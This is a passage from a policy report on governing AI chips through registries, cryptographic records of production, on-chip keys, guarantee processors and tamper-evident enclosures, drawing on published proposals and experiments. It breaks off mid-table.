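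Several proposals from 2025 vary the same design. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would follow each chip from fabrication to destruction. Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would register chips at manufacture and also record what each owner intends to use them for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have owners and data-centre operators, rather than factories, register their chips and locations, and rates this as highly feasible in under a year. This approach is quick because it needs no production data, but an owner with something to hide could choose not to register, and a regulator without a count of chips made could not tell.

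*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for registering chips, in the form of a draft US regulation. The chips' previous owner would report a transfer to BIS by the end of the following month. The report would name the product, its new owner and the operator of the new location, and would give the dates and whether the item had been declared lost. It would also include each item's serial number, which the draft defines as whichever unique identifier on the device is hardest to tamper with and can still be inspected. The duty would apply to transfers that involve a foreign place or company and exceed 100 items in three months.

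That threshold limits paperwork but would exclude some of the trade that worries the two researchers. Based on news reports, they estimate that a smuggler sells an average of about 200 GPUs a year, or 50 a quarter. A lawful distributor could sell that many to a front company without having to report it. The draft also covers only ECCN 4A090, the export category for computers and components that contain controlled chips. Bare chips have their own category, so the draft seems to leave out GPUs shipped from the packaging plant to the server maker.

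| Proposal | Who reports | When a chip enters | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Inspectors at fabs, then each holder | Custody starts with the wafer; directory entry at the final owner | Owners report resale and damage; inspectors investigate large losses |
| Sastry and colleagues | Producers, sellers and resellers | When the producer reports a transfer | Resellers report; auditors look for diversion |
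| Convergence Analysis | Manufacturers, then owners | At manufacture | Owners report transfers |
| Belfield | Producers, sellers and resellers | At fabrication | Resellers report; tracking ends with destruction |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Owners and data-centre operators | When the owner registers it | Each sale updates owner and location |
| Grunewald and Fist | Owner before each transfer | First large transfer involving a foreign party | Further foreign transfers; a field for lost items |

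Failed and scrapped chips get little attention. Sastry and colleagues discuss transfers but not how a ledger should treat a chip that stops working, and Grunewald and Fist's proposed form has a place for lost items but not for destroyed ones. Anyone whose chips have gone to a forbidden buyer could therefore claim that the chips failed and were scrapped. Shavit proposes investigating when an owner reports an unusually large loss, and having inspectors check a random sample of the chips listed in the directory.

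*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives a newer reason for a registry. A developer might spread a training run over many small sites to avoid attention. This is less efficient than using one large data centre, so the developer needs more chips in total. If a registry covers most of the world's AI chips, collecting enough unregistered chips would require large-scale smuggling or secret manufacturing.

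### A fingerprint of TSMC's production records

A registry depends on an accurate list of chips. Cankaya worries that someone inside TSMC could alter its records to hide smuggled chips, and cites the detention of three people in August 2025 on suspicion of stealing the company's process secrets. Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of its records now, before any dispute about them arises.

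The method depends on a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same record always gives the same string, any change gives a different one, and in practice nobody can work backwards from the string to the record. A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. Suppose that TSMC has records A, B, C and D for four chips, and write H for the hash function:

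1. TSMC hashes each record, which gives a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C) and d = H(D).
2. It joins the results in pairs and hashes them again, which gives p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d).
3. It hashes the two results together, which gives the root, r = H(p, q).

TSMC publishes the root, r, and keeps everything else private. If an employee later changes record C, then c, q and r all change. Anyone who recalculates the root from the altered archive will get a value different from the published one.

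TSMC can also prove that chip C was in the original list without disclosing the other records. It gives an inspector C and two hashes, d and p. The inspector calculates c from C, then q from c and d, then r from p and q, and compares r with the published root. The proof needs two extra hashes for a list of four chips and only 20 for a list of about a million, because each level of the tree halves the number of branches.

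Cankaya suggests publishing a new root whenever TSMC adds a batch of chips, without stating its size, so that competitors learn nothing about output. Inspectors with clearance could see individual records if they needed to. The cost would be close to nothing. Web browsers already rely on the same technique through Certificate Transparency, a public system that has logged more than 2.5 billion website certificates since 2013.

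The root exposes a later change but cannot restore the original entry, so TSMC would still need a safe copy of the archive. It also cannot show that the first list was complete. If TSMC made a fifth chip, E, and never recorded it, the root for the other four would look normal. An inspector who found E in a data centre could discover the omission, because TSMC would be unable to connect E to any published root, but the omission would go undetected if E stayed in a hidden data centre.

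The root also doesn't show where the chips went, which Cankaya acknowledges is the harder question. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC's archive could contain the correct number for each of those dies without showing that Huawei was the real customer.

Cankaya considers a false first record far-fetched, since someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and keep TSMC's employees quiet about it. This argument is fairly convincing for chips made before anyone took a registry seriously, but weaker for future production, because anyone who knows about the registry has a reason to keep chips out of it from the start. Sastry and colleagues point to other checks for that problem, such as instruments on the manufacturing equipment and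 scrutiny of a fab's purchases of materials.

The proposal also assumes that TSMC has the records. The title says "most definitely", but the text says "in all likelihood", based on the existence of the ECID standard and the usefulness of such numbers for tracking production faults. The inference is reasonable given how other manufacturers work, but TSMC has not confirmed it, and nobody outside the company can be sure how far back the archive goes.

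### Where registration should start

Chips can first be registered at wafer test, when each die gets its number. A list made then would include every die, but many never become AI chips. Some fail later, and a Teradyne manager told Semiconductor Engineering that statistical screening after the test can turn a passing die into a reject. Test results can also determine which type of package a die goes into. A regulator with this list would know the number of dies, but not how many products they will become or whether export controls will apply to those products.

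Registering chips at shipment lets the registry record an owner immediately, because the seller knows the buyer by then. But the regulator has to trust the seller's count, and a chip taken from the plant before shipment would never be registered.

Final test is the best single place to start registering chips. By then the product is complete and the plant knows its grade. A test machine can read the processor's ECID while a camera reads the code on the package, and one registry entry can then link both identifiers to the memory stacks in the assembly record. However, more plants would have to report than if chips were registered at the interposer step.

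A registry that began at final test would also need the wafer-test count as a check. Ansari likens chip registries to nuclear material accounting, in which inspectors compare what enters a plant with what leaves it. Suppose 1,000 good dies enter a packaging plant that puts two in each GPU. If 470 GPUs pass final test and 20 fail, they account for 980 dies, and the plant reports that it broke the other 20 before assembly. The plant should then have 60 scrapped dies, 40 in the failed GPUs and 20 broken. If it could show only 45, an inspector would ask about the other 15.

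Chips would thus be counted at wafer test and registered at final test, and the first owner would be added at shipment. Most of the data for the first two steps probably exists already, but different companies hold it. The chip designer is the natural company to combine it, because it has contracts with all of them. But the designer has a commercial interest in the result, so a regulator would want to compare some of its figures directly with those of the fab and the packaging plant.

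### Confidentiality, cost and chips already sold

Chip companies have good reasons to object to an open registry. An ECID normally includes the lot and wafer, and a competitor who saw enough ECIDs could start to estimate production. Under SEMI's draft standard, an identifier should not reveal what the device is, its lot number, or how many the supplier shipped. The manufacturer keeps those details and releases them under a confidentiality agreement. A registry could work the same way, with inspectors requesting a chip's manufacturing history only when they investigate that chip.

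The list of owners is harder to protect because the regulator needs it. Sastry and colleagues warn that thieves would want such a database and that an oppressive government could misuse it. They suggest limiting the registry to chips for large AI systems and exempting small consumers. Shavit would also exempt individual buyers as long as they hold a small share of the chips.

Cost is a weaker objection. A business development director at the data company PDF Solutions told Semiconductor Engineering that estimates for connecting one factory to a shared blockchain ledger start at $100,000, excluding maintenance and the work of identifying each chip. At that minimum, a plant handling 72,000 GPUs a month would incur a one-time cost of about $1.40 per GPU if it spread the expense over the first month's output alone. An ordinary database would probably be cheaper.

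Acting on the information would cost more. Convergence Analysis doubted that BIS could enforce a registration rule without extra funding. Grunewald and Fist think BIS could introduce their version within its existing budget, but also report that BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Both views can be right, because storing reports costs much less than sending someone abroad to find 200 missing GPUs.

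A new rule at packaging plants can't register chips that have already left them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns security devices for AI chips, proposes a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. It predicts that a census could reduce the unaccounted computing power to a marginal amount, but this is optimistic for smuggled chips, because sales records would lead only to the last lawful buyer. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

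A census would still be useful, because an inspector who later found one of those chips could trace it to the distributor that sold it. That only works if the fabs, packaging plants and designers keep their old production and sales records. A government could require this long before deciding what kind of registry it wants.

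## Engineering evidence: installing keys and security modules

Unlike an ECID, a secret key that stays inside the chip can prove the chip's identity. Many data-centre chips already hold such a key, because cloud companies want to confirm that their hardware is genuine and runs unaltered software. In the public designs, the chip receives or generates the key while on a test machine. A testing plant is therefore one of the few places where a government could require a key in every new chip.

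### What a root of trust does

A root of trust uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The private key stays in the chip and produces digital signatures. The public key can check those signatures but can't produce them, so the manufacturer can give it to anyone. The manufacturer also issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a genuine chip.

Together these allow remote attestation, in which a chip proves its identity or state to a distant checker:

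1. As the chip starts, its root of trust computes a hash of the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip.
2. The checker sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number together. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old reply as a current one.
4. The checker uses the certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compares the hash with the value for approved firmware.

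This identifies the chip and its firmware. It doesn't reveal who owns the chip or what it is computing, unless the designer adds further measurements to the report.

The circuit is small. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia have contributed to. CHIPS Alliance (2024), the industry group that maintains the code, says Caliptra occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre, well under a thousandth of the area of a large GPU die. Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips.

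A fab prints every die of a given model from the same patterns, so a secret in the design would be the same in every chip. Each die therefore has to get its own secret during manufacture, either from outside or from a random number generator on the die. The certificate also has to be issued early, because its signer must know that the public key came from a genuine chip. That is easiest to establish while the manufacturer still has the chip, since someone could later submit a key from a counterfeit.

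### How the public designs install keys

OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, has unusually detailed public documentation. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* starts from the assumption that neither the fab nor the OSAT can keep a secret. Apart from the chip, the only equipment on the factory floor that the design trusts with secrets is a local server attached to a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that stores keys and signs with them without revealing them. The process runs as follows:

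1. At wafer test, the test machine writes a device number and a set of passwords into the die's permanent memory. It can then lock the die for the journey to the next plant.
2. After packaging, another test machine unlocks the chip, finishes the tests and moves the chip into its production state. This closes the debugging connections through which an engineer could read the chip's internals.
3. The chip either generates its own secrets or receives them from the server, which encrypts them so that only that chip can read them.
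4. The server signs a certificate for the chip's public key.
5. The server sends the certificate to an online registry, where later owners can look it up.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, the hardware blocks the installation of certain root secrets while the chip is in its test state, when debugging is possible.

The test machine therefore handles the device number, the public key and the certificate, but handles any secrets only in encrypted form. A plant can count chips and record their public keys without being able to impersonate any of them. The registry in step 5 is close to what a government would want because its identifiers are hard to copy, and the manufacturer produces it anyway. But a chip that skipped these steps could still compute, and its missing certificate would matter only if a cloud customer, an inspector or another chip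 checked for one.

OpenTitan's method for recognising a genuine chip on the test machine assumes that the fab and the OSAT don't work together to defeat it, although the design includes some protection if they do. This assumption fits AI chips poorly because TSMC does both jobs for some of them.

Caliptra uses a similar sequence. Each chip gets a 512-bit secret seed from its own random number generator or from an outside source such as an HSM. The chip derives its key pair from the seed and produces a certificate request, which the test machine forwards to an HSM for signing. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes all of this work as happening at final test but lets the chip company choose another stage. The main specification excludes the OSAT's role in testing and initialising chips. A chip could therefore comply fully with Caliptra without anyone outside the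 chip company knowing which plant installed its secret.

Who signs the certificate depends on the business arrangement. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a presentation by Trippel, Munjal and other Google and Microsoft engineers, describes three such arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who installs the secret | Who certifies the key | Condition on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company makes chips for its own use | The company | The company, at once or later | The company manages the whole process |
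| A vendor makes chips for one customer | The vendor | The customer, when the chips arrive | Secret installed, no certificate yet |
| A vendor sells chips to anyone | The vendor | The vendor | Secret and certificate both installed |

In all three, a test machine collects the certificate request, so the plant does much the same work. But a regulator would have to ask different companies for the list of certificates. A rule that no chip may leave the plant without a certificate would suit a company that sells to anyone, but it would require a vendor with a single customer to change its process.

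### What Nvidia discloses

Nvidia's Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, introduced a root of trust on the die and start-up measurements that the chip can attest, according to Nvidia. The reference page *nvidia hopper h100*, from the security software company Edgeless Systems, says that every H100 has a unique private key burned into its fuses "at production time" and that Nvidia's certificate authority certifies the matching public key. "Production time" could mean wafer test, final test or a later step. Neither source specifies which plant burns in the key or whether the GPU generates it.

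More is publicly known about the switch trays that connect GPUs in a rack. Nvidia describes a chain of certificates in which a company-wide root authority certifies an intermediate authority at headquarters. That authority certifies provisioning authorities for each manufacturing facility, and those certify the individual trays. If one facility were compromised, Nvidia could in principle revoke that facility's authority without affecting the others. The keys are in a separate security chip in the tray, so this is only weak evidence of how Nvidia might provision its GPUs. A regulator that wanted to inspect GPU provisioning would first have to ask Nvidia where it happens.

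### Where a new security module could go

Governments might want more from a chip than an identity, such as a limit on use or a record of computation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several places to put the necessary hardware, only one of which truly depends on a packaging plant.

The quickest option is to use a module already in the die. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each Nvidia GPU has between 10 and 40 small general-purpose processors, and one of them can access everything in the GPU, including its memory controllers. New firmware might make such a processor check a licence or log usage. The chip accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, so Nvidia would have to cooperate, but it would not have to redesign the chip. The update could also reach chips that left the plant years ago. The plant would have a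 role only if the new function needed a fuse setting or key that the chip lacked.

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from an American security think tank, notes that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features this would need. It also warns that companies don't usually design these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. Existing modules are therefore better suited to chips held by a cooperative cloud company than to chips bought from a smuggler.

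The packaging plant would have to install a separate security die, which would sit beside the processor on the interposer. This would require a new package layout and probably changes to the processor, since the two dies have to communicate. Petrie and Aarne point out that putting the security circuit on the processor die makes it harder to divert chips before the circuit is added, because the same mask prints both. With a separate die, an inspector would have to check that the plant had used one security die for every processor, much as a registry would reconcile dies and finished GPUs. The advantage of a separate die is that a different company, perhaps in a different country, could make it.

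A module can be added to the circuit board without a new GPU or any work by the packaging plant. It could be a plug-in management card or a replacement for the network card, which handles traffic between a server and the rest of the data centre. Amazon already puts its own network cards into Nvidia's rack systems. A buyer can separate a board-level module from the GPU more easily than a circuit inside the package, so this option relies heavily on a protective enclosure.

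| Option | New chip design needed? | Where the work happens | Does it depend on a back-end plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firmware for an existing module | No | Chip designer, then the data centre | Only for missing keys or fuse settings |
| New circuit on the processor die | Yes | Fab | Only for installing its keys |
| Separate security die | Yes, for the package and probably the processor | Advanced-packaging plant | Yes |
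| Module on the board | Not for the GPU, possibly for the module | Server maker or data centre | No |

Options that need new silicon are slow. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading AI chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers began in December 2026, chips with the new hardware would displace older chips between mid-2030 and late 2034.

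### The guarantee processor

The best-developed proposal for an added module is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a small "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip or group of chips, inside a protective enclosure. The processor would monitor the chip's work and sign limited statements about it, for example that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train. The developer could prove this to a rival or regulator without handing over the model. The processor could optionally also block work that broke agreed rules.

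This asks much more of the hardware than proving an identity does. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have:

- access to trustworthy measurements, such as memory contents, network traffic or power use
- enough speed to recheck the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 main computing units, or about 1/192 of the chip's power
- a reliable clock, a secure random number generator and cryptography that doesn't leak information through timing or power use
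- a way to accept updates only from the parties entitled to approve them
- a design simple and open enough for people who distrust its maker to audit

They also set a rough limit of 1% to 2% on the extra cost to AI developers in ordinary use, and perhaps 5% where a regulation requires it.

For the strongest guarantees, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which would encrypt it. The computing power this takes depends on where the processor sits. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte, and an H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion simple operations a second. The fast links between GPUs carry 900 billion bytes a second, so encrypting them would take 900 billion × 75, or 67.5 trillion operations a second, about 3% of the chip's capacity. Encrypting all traffic to the HBM, at about 3,000 billion bytes a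 second, would take 11%, and encrypting the slower connection to the wider network, at 128 billion, would take 0.5%.

The last figure helps explain why Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outsiders to modify. Network cards also often already have encryption hardware. A guarantee processor inside the package would have better access to the chip's work and be harder to remove, but it would have to handle much more data. The network card version, which depends least on a packaging plant, is therefore the easiest to build soon.

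Petrie and colleagues are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but say early versions may have weaker security and support only simpler rules. Petrie and Aarne budget $10 million to $100 million for an outside group to develop a working version, including 10 to 40 person-years to design the guarantee processor's circuit. Deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts fitted easily into existing data centres, but would otherwise have to wait for the AI chip companies.

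Their target was large-scale deployment by 2027. Hardware built into the chip is now very unlikely to meet that date, because a manufacturer starting in December 2026 would need until at least the end of 2027 for the design changes alone. A prototype can measure power use at high resolution, but that is a small part of the full system. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much performance a chip would lose if one processor mediated all its traffic, and that this processor would be a single point of failure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop that included hardware-security researchers, and lists tamper resistance, privacy and the time needed for large-scale use among the open problems.

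### Chips that stay locked until activation

Keys can also determine whether a chip works at all. In 2008 Jarrod Roy, Farinaz Koushanfar and Igor Markov proposed EPIC ("ending piracy of integrated circuits") for designers who feared that a fab would make extra chips and sell them privately. The designer adds logic gates that disrupt the circuit unless they receive the right key. When a new chip first powers up, it generates its own key pair, and the plant sends the public key to the designer. The designer encrypts the unlocking key so that only that chip can read it, signs the message and sends it back.

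EPIC treats only the designer as trustworthy. Roy and colleagues evaluated it through analysis and circuit designs and concluded that it would have a negligible effect on speed and power use. The designer would know how many chips it had activated but would still rely on the plant's report of how many had failed.

Gustavo Contreras, Tauhidur Rahman and Mark Tehranipoor tried to remove that dependence in 2013 with a method called secure split-test. Each chip scrambles its test results so that only the designer can interpret them. The plant runs the tests and sends the results to the designer, who decides which dies to package, checks them again after packaging and unlocks only those that pass. This requires the designer and the plant to exchange messages about every chip both before and after packaging. The same group published a version the next year that aimed to reduce this communication.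 Like EPIC, the 2013 proposal was a research design that its inventors had not tried on a production line.

In 2015 Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik recovered the keys to most of the locked circuits they examined, including circuits locked in EPIC's style. Researchers have since proposed stronger locks and found weaknesses in many of those too. But the exchange of messages does not depend on this kind of lock. A modern root of trust could keep the chip from starting until it received a signed activation message.

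OpenTitan and Caliptra already use part of this idea. Trippel and colleagues describe Caliptra's initial state as a "brick", and the chip must pass through several more states before it is usable. In OpenTitan's process, the local server gives the test machine the passwords that unlock each chip. The lock therefore protects chips in transit but does not stop the plant from activating extra chips.

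If a government held the activation key instead, registration would be very hard to skip, because an unregistered chip would not work. The volume would be manageable, since a plant that ships 72,000 GPUs a month needs about 100 activations an hour. Dependence on the activation office is a harder problem, because a one-day outage would leave 2,400 GPUs waiting. Designers would also have to build the lock into new chips, and buyers abroad would know that a foreign government had decided whether their hardware would start.

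### The plant as a target

A plant that installs keys becomes a more attractive target for spies and criminals. Someone who stole one chip's private key could impersonate that chip. Someone who controlled a facility's signing key could do much more damage, by producing valid certificates for chips that don't exist. CHIPS Alliance advises chip companies to consider whether the equipment that installs secrets could give several chips the same one, and whether anyone could replace a certificate request on its way to the HSM. It calls security during manufacturing critical but leaves the details to each company. A law that required Caliptra in every AI chip would therefore not make the plants secure. The government would need separate rules for the plants, and probably audits that compared the number of certificates signed with the number of chips that passed final test.

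Buyers worry instead that a security module could give its maker or a government hidden access. A well-known precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s for encrypting communications. CNAS describes how the chip's built-in back door let officials read private data.

AI chips came under the same suspicion in 2025. On 31 July, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume sales of the H20 in China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts who had reportedly described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

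Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Five days after the summons, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that chips should not have built-in kill switches, because hackers could exploit any control that a government could use. Reber accepted optional software tools that the owner controls, such as those for finding or wiping a lost phone.

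Both sides had commercial or political reasons for their positions. China wanted its companies to buy more domestic chips, and Nvidia wanted to sell the H20. An outsider could not settle the question without access to the chip's full design. The dispute suggests that a proposal for chip controls can reduce trust in a manufacturer before anyone builds the controls. Buyers may not object equally to every kind of module, though, since remote attestation can prove a chip's identity without letting anyone switch it off.

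### Proposed answers to the trust problem

On-chip key generation addresses the narrowest part of the problem. If the chip creates its own secret, the plant never has a copy to lose or hand over. Caliptra also lets an owner add random data after delivery, which gives the chip a new identity that someone with only the factory secret could not reproduce. The owner still has to receive and register the chip securely the first time. OpenTitan gives each chip separate manufacturer and owner identities. The owner identity changes with each transfer (OpenTitan, *Device Attestation*), and the previous owner or the manufacturer must sign before a new owner can install its keys (OpenTitan, *Ownership Transfer*). A registry could use the manufacturer identity to track the chip and the signed transfer as evidence of a sale. These measures do not rule out a hidden function elsewhere on the chip.

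Open designs address hidden functions more directly, since anyone can examine the published circuits and code of OpenTitan or Caliptra. Petrie and colleagues suggest building the guarantee processor from one of them. But a published design doesn't prove that the plant made the same circuit, and either circuit may sit inside a larger chip whose design is secret. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose physically scanning a random sample of finished chips and comparing the scans with the design. They also suggest having guarantee processors from several manufacturers check each other's results, though they acknowledge that one compromised processor might then sabotage the chip. A separate security die would make scanning easier, because inspectors could examine a small, simple part without seeing the AI processor's trade secrets.

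Multi-party oversight would stop any one government from controlling the module. An update would need signatures from a minimum number of parties, for example three out of five, and major changes could need more signatures than minor ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own list of the chips' public keys, so that outsiders could compare the lists. A chip that appeared on only one list would prompt an investigation.

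Fears of a kill switch are harder to answer. Petrie and colleagues would keep the circuit that disables a chip after tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. However, one optional feature is an operating licence that the chip must renew, perhaps every three months. Whoever issues the licences could stop the chip by withholding one. Requiring several governments to agree would limit that power, but a buyer who wanted no outside control would still object. A module that only verifies claims avoids this problem, but it relies on governments to act when a chip fails a check.

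This oversight would have to take place where the keys are installed. For most AI chips, that probably means letting observers from rival governments into plants in Taiwan or the testing companies that serve them. An arrangement between the United States and its allies seems achievable. Chinese observers in a TSMC plant are much harder to imagine, yet no other buyer has raised doubts about hidden access as publicly as China has.

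## Engineering evidence: packages and enclosures that show tampering

A secret key proves a chip's identity only as long as nobody else can obtain it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable governments, reports that commercial chip security excludes physical attacks from its threat model. This gap is more serious in compute governance because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the attacker may be the chip's owner, who has the hardware and plenty of time.

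### What "packaging" means

An ordinary chip package is not a security device. A seal is a tag or strip across a joint, such as the edge of a server's cover, that breaks or changes when somebody opens the joint. A protective enclosure surrounds a whole device and often has sensors in its walls.

Writers on AI governance often call the enclosure "packaging". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) explains in a footnote that the word there means a security enclosure rather than a cardboard box. It doesn't mean the chip package either, and a reader who assumes it does could wrongly conclude that a chip packaging plant like TSMC's in Tainan would install these enclosures.

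In most designs, a packaging plant couldn't seal the enclosure, because everything that belongs inside must be in place first. The plant has the processor and memory but not the board or the network card. The server maker assembles these parts, so a factory like Foxconn's is the earliest place to seal a tray or enclose a board.

The packaging plant could protect the package itself, for example with a lid or coating that shows tampering, or with sensing wires in the lid. Petrie and Aarne note that such a small boundary would protect the chip from early in the supply chain, and that tampering inside it would probably require advanced laboratory equipment. They would still add a larger enclosure around the package.

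A plant could also help with two simpler measures. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. An inspector would learn more from an X-ray if the packaging plant had X-rayed the same package when it was new. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components, so that parts compare identifiers and don't work in a new combination. The packaging plant already has the information about which processor and memory belong together.

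### Evidence, response and proof

O'Gara and colleagues call a design tamper-evident only if an inspector can see tampering quickly and cheaply. Besides tamper-evident and tamper-responding designs, they define two kinds meant to keep attackers out. A tamper-resistant design makes tampering too expensive for some attackers but not all. A tamper-proof design would defeat every relevant attacker, whatever their skills and budget.

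*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a chip "tamper-proof" if opening its enclosure destroys the chip, but O'Gara and colleagues would call that destruction a response to tampering.

The right response to tampering depends on what the enclosure protects. To keep data secret, Petrie and Aarne would erase the data and make sure somebody finds out about the attack. Each chip could regularly send an "all OK" signal, and an inspector would investigate any chip that stopped. But a processor that has lost its keys may still compute, so to enforce a limit on future use, the enclosure would have to disable the processor permanently before an attacker could remove the limit.

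### The main designs

Seals are the simplest option because they need no power and no change to the chip. An attacker might replace a plain seal with a copy, so a better seal has a random surface pattern that is very hard to reproduce. The factory photographs the pattern, and an inspector later compares the seal's pattern with the photograph.

Monitored meshes respond to tampering without an inspector. The mesh is a fine pattern of conductors in the enclosure wall, and a circuit continuously measures its electrical properties. A break changes the reading and triggers the response. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, write that manufacturers relied on such battery-powered monitoring for decades because the enclosure has to detect an intrusion even when the device is off. They criticise the battery for adding weight, making the system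 less robust, preventing long storage and complicating shipping. They also argue that a circuit running on so little power can't measure very sensitively.

These drawbacks would be worse for an enclosure fitted at a packaging plant. The battery would have to last from the day the package left the plant until somebody switched on the server, including time in storage and on the board assembly line. O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying power throughout shipment, much as some goods are kept refrigerated in transit.

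Obermaier and Immler recommended building a PUF, or physical fingerprint, into the enclosure instead. When the device starts, it measures the fingerprint and turns it into a key, which unlocks the device's other secrets. If somebody damaged the enclosure while the power was off, the measurement would be different and the key would be lost. The SRAM fingerprints that can identify a chip don't detect this damage, because they depend on the chip's memory cells rather than the enclosure.

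*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* presents a cover that needs no battery and is easier to manufacture than earlier enclosures, because it uses standard flexible circuit-board technology instead of specialised equipment. Changes in the surroundings also affect the measurement. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that error correction has to compensate for those changes while still allowing an intrusion to destroy the key. This may be harder around an AI chip, whose temperature changes with its workload. Petrie and Aarne add that generating the key might take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks, so a PUF enclosure may also need active sensors that respond in milliseconds.

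A newer method uses radio to monitor a whole computer. One antenna inside the case transmits to another, and the received signal depends on how everything in the case reflects it. The system compares this signal with a reference recorded in a trusted place. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a working desktop computer fitted with a panel of 64 switchable reflectors. A robot pushed a 0.3 mm thick needle into the case at 250 positions. The researchers set the alarm threshold at the largest change measured in the undisturbed case, so the test produced no false alarms.

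The system detected every needle when it used 7 GHz of radio bandwidth. A band that wide can interfere with other equipment and conflict with radio regulations, so the system was also tested with 20 MHz of bandwidth. With one fixed reflector setting and the best choice of frequency, it missed 77% of the needles. In a further test of 50 random settings at that frequency, the miss rate ranged from 36% to 70%. Changing the settings unpredictably also makes it harder for an attacker to imitate a normal reading. The measuring instrument was outside the case, so a finished product would need a version small enough to fit inside.

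### Tests on AI hardware

Nobody appears to have published a test of a tamper-detecting enclosure on a modern AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not extensively tested existing protections on the high-performance chips used for AI training. They suggested experimenting on reprogrammable chips if AI chip designers would not cooperate. A company called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that the company's product prevents even nanometre-scale modifications. The advertisement includes no test results, and one of the engineering jobs is to build prototypes.

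The closest public experiment tested a response to tampering but no way to detect it. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, describes eight attempts to destroy Nvidia P100s, an older model of data-centre GPU, with small explosive charges. Licensed specialists supervised the attempts. Four clearly destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had little clear effect.

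According to the summary, the method is reliable when the charge is in the right place. But the eight attempts used different arrangements, so they show that destruction is possible but give little evidence of how often any one arrangement would work. The speaker suggests that manufacturers could fit a tamper sensor and a charge when they package the chip. The plant would then need permits to handle explosives, and the finished product would have to pass transport safety tests, so a packaging company would probably prefer most other responses to tampering.

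In a less drastic proposal, Petrie and Aarne describe a chip with thousands or millions of tiny one-time switches that would permanently disable it if the enclosure detected tampering. The designer would have to build the switches into the processor, so nobody could add them to an existing chip.

### Heat, connections and repairs

Existing enclosures mostly protect much smaller and cooler hardware. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the GPUs in a 72-GPU rack could give off about 86 kilowatts. An enclosure for such hardware would have to release that heat while still preventing intrusion.

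A tamper-evident boundary between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the boundary surrounds both, air or liquid has to cross it. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that leaves no straight path inside, while a radio sensor monitors the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

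Data also has to cross the boundary, and any link that leaves the enclosure needs encryption to stop outsiders from reading or altering the data. A larger enclosure keeps more links inside but is harder to maintain. The table's entries on who could close each boundary are inferred from the order in which factories assemble the parts.

| Boundary | Who could close it | How heat gets out | Links that cross it | If one GPU fails |
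|---|---|---|---|---|
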